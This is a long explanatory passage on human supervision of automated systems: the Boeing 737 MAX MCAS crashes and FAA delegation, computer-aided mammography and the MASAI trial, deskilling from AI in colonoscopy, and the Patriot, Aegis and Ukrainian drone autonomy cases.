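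The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two vanes disagreed. The alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the aircraft because the software tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and told neither its customers nor the FAA until after the first crash. The MAX also lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize warnings. The FAA had granted Boeing an exception after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive.

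Bainbridge worried about operators who must suddenly take over from a machine they have only been watching. The MAX's pilots were in a worse position because they did not know the automated system existed.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to judge, on its behalf, whether designs meet its rules, rather than checking every part of a new aircraft itself. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate work in a similar way. Delegation is attractive because the people who best understand an aircraft usually work for the company building it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider even extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided that the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly. A related problem arises in military AI when vendors test their own products.

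The FAA had few staff to supervise Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, 24 of whom were engineers. Those engineers had to cover five families of airliner. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and handed over more as the project went on. At first it kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but it later delegated those too. Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, so even an attentive FAA engineer would have struggled to see the whole system.

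Some of Boeing's delegated reviewers noticed the danger. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, a reviewer raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, dismissed the concerns, and the reviewer did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four of these reviewers also knew about the ten-second simulator result. The House committee acknowledges that staying silent did not break a rule in every case.

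The reviewers asked the right questions about the flaws that later contributed to both crashes, but they put them to colleagues who had a schedule to meet. This failure differed from the lapses of attention that psychologists study in the laboratory. The reviewers also had reasons to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated staff, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing instructed these staff in its procedures to try to settle a problem inside the company before taking it to the FAA.

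The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA had been more closely involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have been safer. That is plausible, but giving government engineers a larger role would not have been enough by itself. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

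### The two flights

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished left-hand vane to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the vane gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. The two pilots were struggling with the aircraft when an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat realised what was happening. He told them to use two cutout switches that disconnect electrical power from the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches.

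The following morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, facing multiple alarms, struggled to raise it. They never identified the cause, and 13 minutes after takeoff the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on using the cutout switches. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the agency estimated that without a software change the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, so the FAA was still relying on pilots to catch the fault.

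On 10 March 2019 the left-hand vane of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. This time the pilots did use the cutout switches. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel, which gets harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser is out of position. They could not turn it far enough. Shortly before the crash, the electric system was active again and MCAS made its fourth and last push. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review later tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

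### Compliance, pilots and maintenance

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had followed the rules for certifying the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft, but it could not establish how Boeing had met some other requirements. Boeing's engineers had not considered MCAS novel, because a version already flew on a military tanker. The panel thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out. The House committee, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, concluded that if an aircraft this dangerous had complied with the rules, the rules needed to be fixed.

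In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing changed its position and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

Other critics blamed the airlines. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airports from 2007 to 2016. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA shut down the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the vane. At Ethiopian Airlines, a whistleblower alleged a pattern of faulty repairs and inaccurate records. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

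Poor maintenance largely explains the Lion Air crash. A working angle-of-attack vane would have prevented it, and a complete log entry might have too. Maintenance explains much less about the Ethiopian crash, because that aircraft had no known technical problems before takeoff.

The argument about pilots is harder to settle. The flight to Jakarta shows that a crew could recover from the fault, but that crew needed a third pilot who was not busy flying the aircraft. Most of the pilots on the fatal flights were experienced. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, yet it sold the MAX to airlines that had never owned the earlier model. Better training would have improved the odds, but a manufacturer that relies on pilots as a safeguard has to design for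 the pilots its customers employ.

### What changed

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. The FAA did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020, later than early predictions of a quick software fix had suggested. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the changes. MCAS now compares readings from both vanes and no longer activates repeatedly. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had spent years trying to avoid.

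In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates decisions about a new safety-critical feature. An assumption that pilots will respond within four seconds would therefore need a government engineer's agreement, although the law does not guarantee that the engineer will have better evidence than Boeing had.

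Congress kept delegation in place. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, so Boeing employees continue to act for the agency in 2026. The FAA had taken over the final sign-off of each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

### Aviation's wider record

Delegation and automation were common in aviation long before the MAX, and flying had become very safe. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Accidents on US airlines had killed one passenger in more than ten years. That period of few deaths ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

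Automation does not account for all of the improvement in safety, because training, engines and air traffic control also improved. But the safety record indicates that people can supervise automatic systems at least to some extent. Aircraft designers usually avoid depending on pilots alone. They use backup sensors and limit how far a faulty system can move the controls, so that a pilot who reacts slowly still has a chance to recover. MCAS had neither protection, even though Boeing's own design instructions called for removing a hazard or designing around it before relying on the pilot.

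Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses, and the FAA offers those who report some protection from penalties. Such reports can expose a weakness long before there are enough crashes to measure it, but they depend on people recognising what went wrong and writing it down. After the flight to Jakarta, the crew logged the symptoms but not the remedy that had worked.

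## Computer-aided reading of mammograms

Many countries offer mammograms, X-rays of the breast, to healthy women to find cancers early. A tumour that a doctor overlooks may stay hidden for a year or more, so to learn how well doctors read mammograms, researchers have to match very large numbers of scans to later diagnoses. American clinics began using software to help with the reading in 1998, years before anyone had checked its everyday results in this way. Swedish researchers later tested a newer AI system in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

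### What the FDA knew in 1998

In June 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system made by the Californian company R2 Technology. A laser scanner digitised the X-ray film, a computer searched the image for possible signs of cancer, and a monitor showed markers over the suspicious areas. According to the FDA (1998), the radiologist, the doctor who interprets the scan, was to read the film in the usual way first, then switch on the markers, and then check the film again for anything missed. The software could not order a test or clear a patient, so a person still made those decisions.

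According to the FDA, radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the software and almost 88 with it. These figures came from the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA also estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, while the other half looked harmless. If the markers helped only with the overlooked cancers, radiologists would have had to catch nearly eight of those ten, so they could have dismissed very few correct markers.

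The FDA had some warning of false alarms. One of its medical officers estimated that the device could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than doctors were then identifying. The officer gave this estimate at the meeting where the agency's advisory panel unanimously endorsed the device, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

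In a later laboratory test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that doctors had passed as normal. Cancer had later appeared in 31 of the women. With the markers, the radiologists caught the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also raised the alarm in 24% of readings of healthy women instead of 17%. Psychologists measure how well people tell targets from everything else with d′, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting both to standard deviations. On these pooled figures, d′ was 0.50 without the markers and 0.51 with them, so the radiologists were hardly better at recognising cancer with the markers, though they suspected it more often.

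### The Medicare payment

Few clinics bought the software before Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to cover it. DOTmed's *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* reports that radiologists used it on about 5% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2001 and about 27% in 2003. By 2008 the figure was 74%. Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who studied the software for years, told Health Imaging's *AIM* that its use "skyrocketed" after the mandate, despite uncertainty about its safety and effectiveness.

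Medicare paid an extra fee for use of the software, which from March 2003 was $19.13 per mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of this, $15.82 covered equipment and running costs, and $3.31 covered the doctor's interpretation. A clinic that used the software on 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year could collect about $191,000 in extra fees, which made it attractive even to clinics that did not fear their competitors. The fee was the same whether the software's markers revealed a cancer, revealed nothing or led to a needless biopsy.

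### Results in ordinary clinics

Researchers in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, measured how radiologists performed with the software in everyday use. Their 2007 analysis covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

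A 2015 analysis covered digital mammograms from 323,973 women at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009, when digital mammograms were replacing film and many radiologists had years of practice with the software. Radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose scans the doctor flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose scans the doctor passes as normal.

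| | 2007 analysis: before software | 2007 analysis: after | 2015 analysis: without software | 2015 analysis: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women called back for tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 scans | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

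At the seven facilities in the 2007 analysis, radiologists called back about 31 more women per 1,000 after adopting the software, and about three more per 1,000 had a biopsy. The number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the women whose scans were read with the software had cancer. The researchers calculated that, even if the rise was real, finding each additional cancer required 157 call-backs and 15 biopsies. The additional cancer might also be a ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. These growths made up 28% of the cancers found before the facilities adopted the software and 37% afterwards.

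The software was not randomly assigned to clinics, so something else may have changed at the seven facilities. A larger follow-up, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), suggests that the 2007 figures overstated the harm. It examined 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities. Where clinics adopted the software, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, but sensitivity still did not improve.

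In the 2015 analysis, the extra false alarms had disappeared, but there was still no benefit. More worryingly, among 107 radiologists who read some scans with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. The researchers urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup and the radiologists may have used the software on harder scans.

### Why the early promise did not hold

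More than a quarter of the women in the laboratory test had cancer, but in the clinics of the 2007 analysis, only about one mammogram in 180 came from a woman with cancer. The software put up to four markers on an average scan, so radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false markers for every one that pointed to a real cancer. A doctor who has dismissed 2,000 markers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. The rarity of cancer in screening also makes radiologists more likely to miss it when it is there, which is known as the prevalence effect.

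A missing marker can also mislead radiologists. In the laboratory test, the software marked the right place in only 16 of the 31 women with cancer. In another reading experiment, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible growths if the software had not marked them. The FDA's procedure was supposed to prevent this automation bias by making the doctor read the film first. But a doctor who knows that the markers are coming may read less carefully, so that the software replaces some of the attention it was meant to supplement. The consortium did not record how radiologists used the markers on each scan, so how often this happened in the clinics is unknown.

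There is also evidence against this explanation. In a large reading experiment with digital mammograms, the markers had no overall effect on radiologists' interpretations. If most doctors ignored the markers, that would explain the lack of benefit without automation bias, but it would not explain the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists.

By 2015 Medicare's fee had fallen to about $7 per scan, but many private insurers paid more than $20, and the software cost the United States over $400 million a year. Critics quoted in Diagnostic Imaging wanted Congress to withdraw the Medicare benefit. Medicare stopped paying a separate fee in 2017, ending an incentive that had rested on the manufacturer's early studies and lasted some 15 years. It now pays the same price for a mammogram whether or not the radiologist uses detection software, so a clinic no longer earns more by using it.

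### The MASAI trial

Screening programmes in much of Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, so that one may catch what the other misses. Trials there have tested whether software can replace one of the two. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, an English randomised trial published in 2008, concluded that one reader using the older software could be an alternative to two readers. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a more selective arrangement in Sweden, where breast radiologists are scarce.

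The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, as the ImageChecker had done.

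The AI arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%. If a share x of the women need two readings and the rest need one, the average is 1 + x readings instead of 2, and the saving is

(1 − x) / 2.

A 44% reduction in readings means that about one examination in eight went to two radiologists, not counting extra readings to settle disagreements.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the trial's researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

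More detection at screening is not proof of better screening, because the additional cancers might be harmless ones. Interval cancers are a tougher test. These are cancers that screening did not find and that come to light before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

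| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. With numbers that small, the true effect could plausibly lie between about 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. Gommers and colleagues therefore called AI-supported reading "non-inferior", meaning they could rule out a worsening beyond a margin set in advance.

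The gain in sensitivity was significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers, about 1.2 of the 1.4, would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening, but they still raise the sensitivity figure. Some would have surfaced later, and finding those early may have helped the women, but others might never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That makes a real benefit more likely, but longer follow-up would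 be needed to establish how many of these women benefited.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that AI can read them alone. It also does not show that fewer women died of breast cancer. It provides little evidence about American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each scan. The software there would be added to a single reader, a use that disappointed after 1998. The AI group had both the triage and the markers, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

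The result also comes from one particular version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version from the trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have sent more of those cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which surface between screenings, so more than half of the women with these cancers would have had a single reader. However, Norwegian radiologists had missed those cancers under their usual arrangement, so a second reader might not have helped.

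### Whether doctors lose the skill

Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist reads most of the scans, with no second to correct mistakes. That radiologist must still be able to find a cancer that the software has scored as low-risk. The trial did not test whether radiologists keep that ability after years of working with AI. The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

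Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The doctors then did some colonoscopies with software that highlighted possible growths on the screen, and others without it. The researchers compared only the unaided colonoscopies, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on AI.

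The study compared two periods that differed in more than their use of AI, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. Since AI normally raises detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Such changes would not explain why doctors in the second period found adenomas less often without AI than with it, but AI would produce that gap even if nobody had lost any skill.

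A Norwegian trial followed the same doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and reports the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of the changes was significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was no better or worse than their rate before AI.

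For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though the two teams measured slightly different things. A smaller loss is still possible. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI while they had it, which suggests that they never relied on it much. Doctors who do rely on it might lose more.

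Pedersen and colleagues think that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Another experiment had found that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when AI is running. If that habit carries over to unaided examinations and fades after the AI is gone, the Polish doctors were temporarily less attentive, not less skilled. The difference would not matter to a patient examined while the system is down, but it would matter to a hospital, because a change of routine can correct a habit more easily than retraining can restore a skill.

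Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators applies to trainee doctors too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors in Krakow who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors did better in their later, independent colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could account for the result.

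## Weapons that engage targets themselves, from Patriot to drones in Ukraine

The crew of an air-defence battery may have less than a minute to decide whether a mark on a radar screen is an incoming missile or a friendly aircraft, and armies have let computers make much of that decision for decades. The US Army's Patriot system, which links a radar and a computer to several missile launchers, entered service in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Like the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, Patriot's computer followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

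### The automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator approves, so there is a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which leaves the human on the loop. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer at the main contractor told him the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to fight the first minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

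In its first guidance, the Army told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraq's Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to work through every step of an engagement by hand. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode, although there were anecdotes of near misses involving friendly aircraft and scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. It then staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training.

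By 2003 the Army had good reason to doubt that Patriot could classify objects reliably, because a series of operational tests had shown it misclassifying what it tracked (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). An Army briefing acknowledged that crews in past exercises in the region had positively identified too few aircraft (Government Executive, 2003, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*). The developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

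Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has a stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, came to similar conclusions. It called the poor performance of the identification equipment "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### The Tornado

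Late on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

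The battery also sent the aircraft a radio query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with a code. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, they knew little about what else was in the sky.

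The crew fired the missile themselves, in self-defence and within their rules of engagement. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither Hawley nor the investigators explain how they measured the time, and they may have counted from different moments. In ten seconds a crew can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows, while a minute might allow a call to headquarters.

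The crew's training discouraged them from using what little time they had. Instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. An Army inquiry later criticised the training for "rote drills".

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone set a launcher to "ready". On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Since the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the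 F/A-18, which the missile destroyed.

The officer either did not know that "ready" would trigger a launch or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, writes in its *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were "in the loop" in both shootdowns. In the F/A-18 case, the system did wait for a human order, but the officer who gave it did not realise it was an order to fire, so the extra approval step added no judgement about the target.

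### Rare mistakes among 41,000 flights

Patriot made very few mistakes relative to the number of aircraft it could have shot at. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, so two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

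If F is the number of friendly flights, f the chance of wrongly engaging each one, M the number of enemy missiles and d the share of them that the system engages, the share of engagements that hit friends is

F × f / (F × f + M × d).

The first row below gives the figures for 2003. The other two rows are hypothetical, and all three assume that the system engages every missile.

| Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Chance of wrongly engaging a flight | Share of engagements that hit friends |
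|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 20,500 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 205,000 | 2% |
| 41,000 | 900 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.2% |

By this measure, the same software would have looked about 80 times better in the heavy missile war its designers built it for. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would have been a poor guide to its performance in Iraq, where missiles were few and friendly aircraft were many. The rate of one in 20,500 is very uncertain because it is based on only two errors, and it includes flights that never came near a Patriot battery.

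The Defense Science Board found that "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq, and recommended giving operators more control. It also wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce mistakes however alert the crew was. Poor identification also put the batteries at risk. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

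### What the Army changed, and how the Navy differs

The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, responded to the second shootdown by barring the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas. Scharre considers this loss of trust worse for the military than the shootdowns themselves, because a weapon is useless if commanders are afraid to switch it on.

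The Army later added oversight to its chain of command and began teaching crews to question what the computer reported, but progress was slow. In a 2006 operational test of new software, Hawley and his team still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently", and the test unit's soldiers were finishing training events without reaching the required standard. Part of the difficulty was that the Pentagon usually evaluates a system shortly before a deadline for approving it, when developers have little time or money left to redesign anything. Hawley found that managers tended to label problems with human performance as training issues and leave them for later, and that most never got fixed.

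The US Navy has a comparable system, Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Scharre contrasts it with Patriot in *Army of None* (2018). Before a mission, an Aegis crew writes rules for how the system should treat objects of a given speed, height and position, and chooses how much the computer may do under each rule. At the most automatic setting the ship fires without further approval, but crews reserve this for attacks too heavy to handle by hand, and a physical key can block all firing. In Scharre's account, Aegis crews use automation to carry out their captain's intentions, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 deferred to choices that engineers had made years earlier.

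The Army moved partway towards the Navy's approach. It concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough to run a Patriot engagement, and tested a larger command post. Hawley compares this post to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

Aegis crews have made serious mistakes too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's system showed it climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes this disaster and the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. The Navy's practice gives people more control over what the machine will do, but it can't ensure that they read the situation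 correctly.

### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Patriot's designers automated firing because incoming missiles are fast. In Ukraine, the main reason for automating drones is that the pilot's radio link keeps failing. Both armies use large numbers of small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone drops low. Pilots therefore tend to lose control in the last few hundred metres of the approach.

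Terminal-guidance software takes over this last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it on the video. The software stores the appearance of the marked patch and looks for the best match in each new video frame. Many times a second, it measures how far the match is from where it should be in the picture and corrects the drone's course. The software can run on board, so the drone continues toward the target if the link fails.

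With this kind of software, the operator still finds the target, judges what it is and decides to attack, but cannot change course or call off the attack once the link is lost. If smoke hides the target or a similar object passes in front of it, the software may follow the wrong object and nobody will be able to correct it. More advanced software recognises categories of object, such as tanks or artillery, and picks out targets without a pilot marking them first. This leaves the software to identify targets, which is the task Patriot got wrong.

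The best-known estimate of the benefit is in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She put the hit rate of drones with such autonomy at about 70% to 80%, compared with 10% to 20% without it. At a 15% hit rate, an army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, compared with about 1.3 at 75%. Even if the true gain were half as large, a country short of drones and pilots would have a strong reason to adopt the software.

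These are field estimates, not results of a published trial, and they will vary with the target, the weather, the pilot and the amount of jamming. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in high numbers. More importantly, a hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the object it is chasing, not how often that object was a legitimate target. A higher hit rate is therefore not evidence that the system identifies targets reliably.

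Some Ukrainian developers let their software follow a target but not choose one, for practical reasons. The two armies share many Soviet-designed vehicles and reuse ones they capture, so a camera may not be able to tell friend from enemy. A soldier who is surrendering can look much like one who is fighting, and civilians still live near parts of the front. Image recognition also tends to be less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, reports in an April 2026 paper that Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition and targeting system, was of little use in Ukraine at first because its training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan.

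Both sides also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and controls instead of radio, so the pilot keeps control until impact. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. But its popularity suggests that many units adopted autonomy to solve a communications problem, and would keep the pilot in control if they could. Steckler's observation that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot is consistent with this.

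### The military case and the objections

People may be too slow to defend against a large salvo of missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts near-autonomous defence in this situation, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause a disaster by holding it back. Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports his view. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. Withdrawing the automatic mode to protect aircrew would have put soldiers on the ground at risk.

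A second argument for autonomy, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the strongest, is that a drone that needs a constant signal is useless once an enemy jams it. The group adds that autonomy is also most dangerous then, because a person who can't reach the drone can't stop it. The danger depends a good deal on what the drone is allowed to do alone. Finishing an attack on a tank that a pilot chose ten seconds earlier is less risky than searching an area for an hour and attacking whatever looks like a target.

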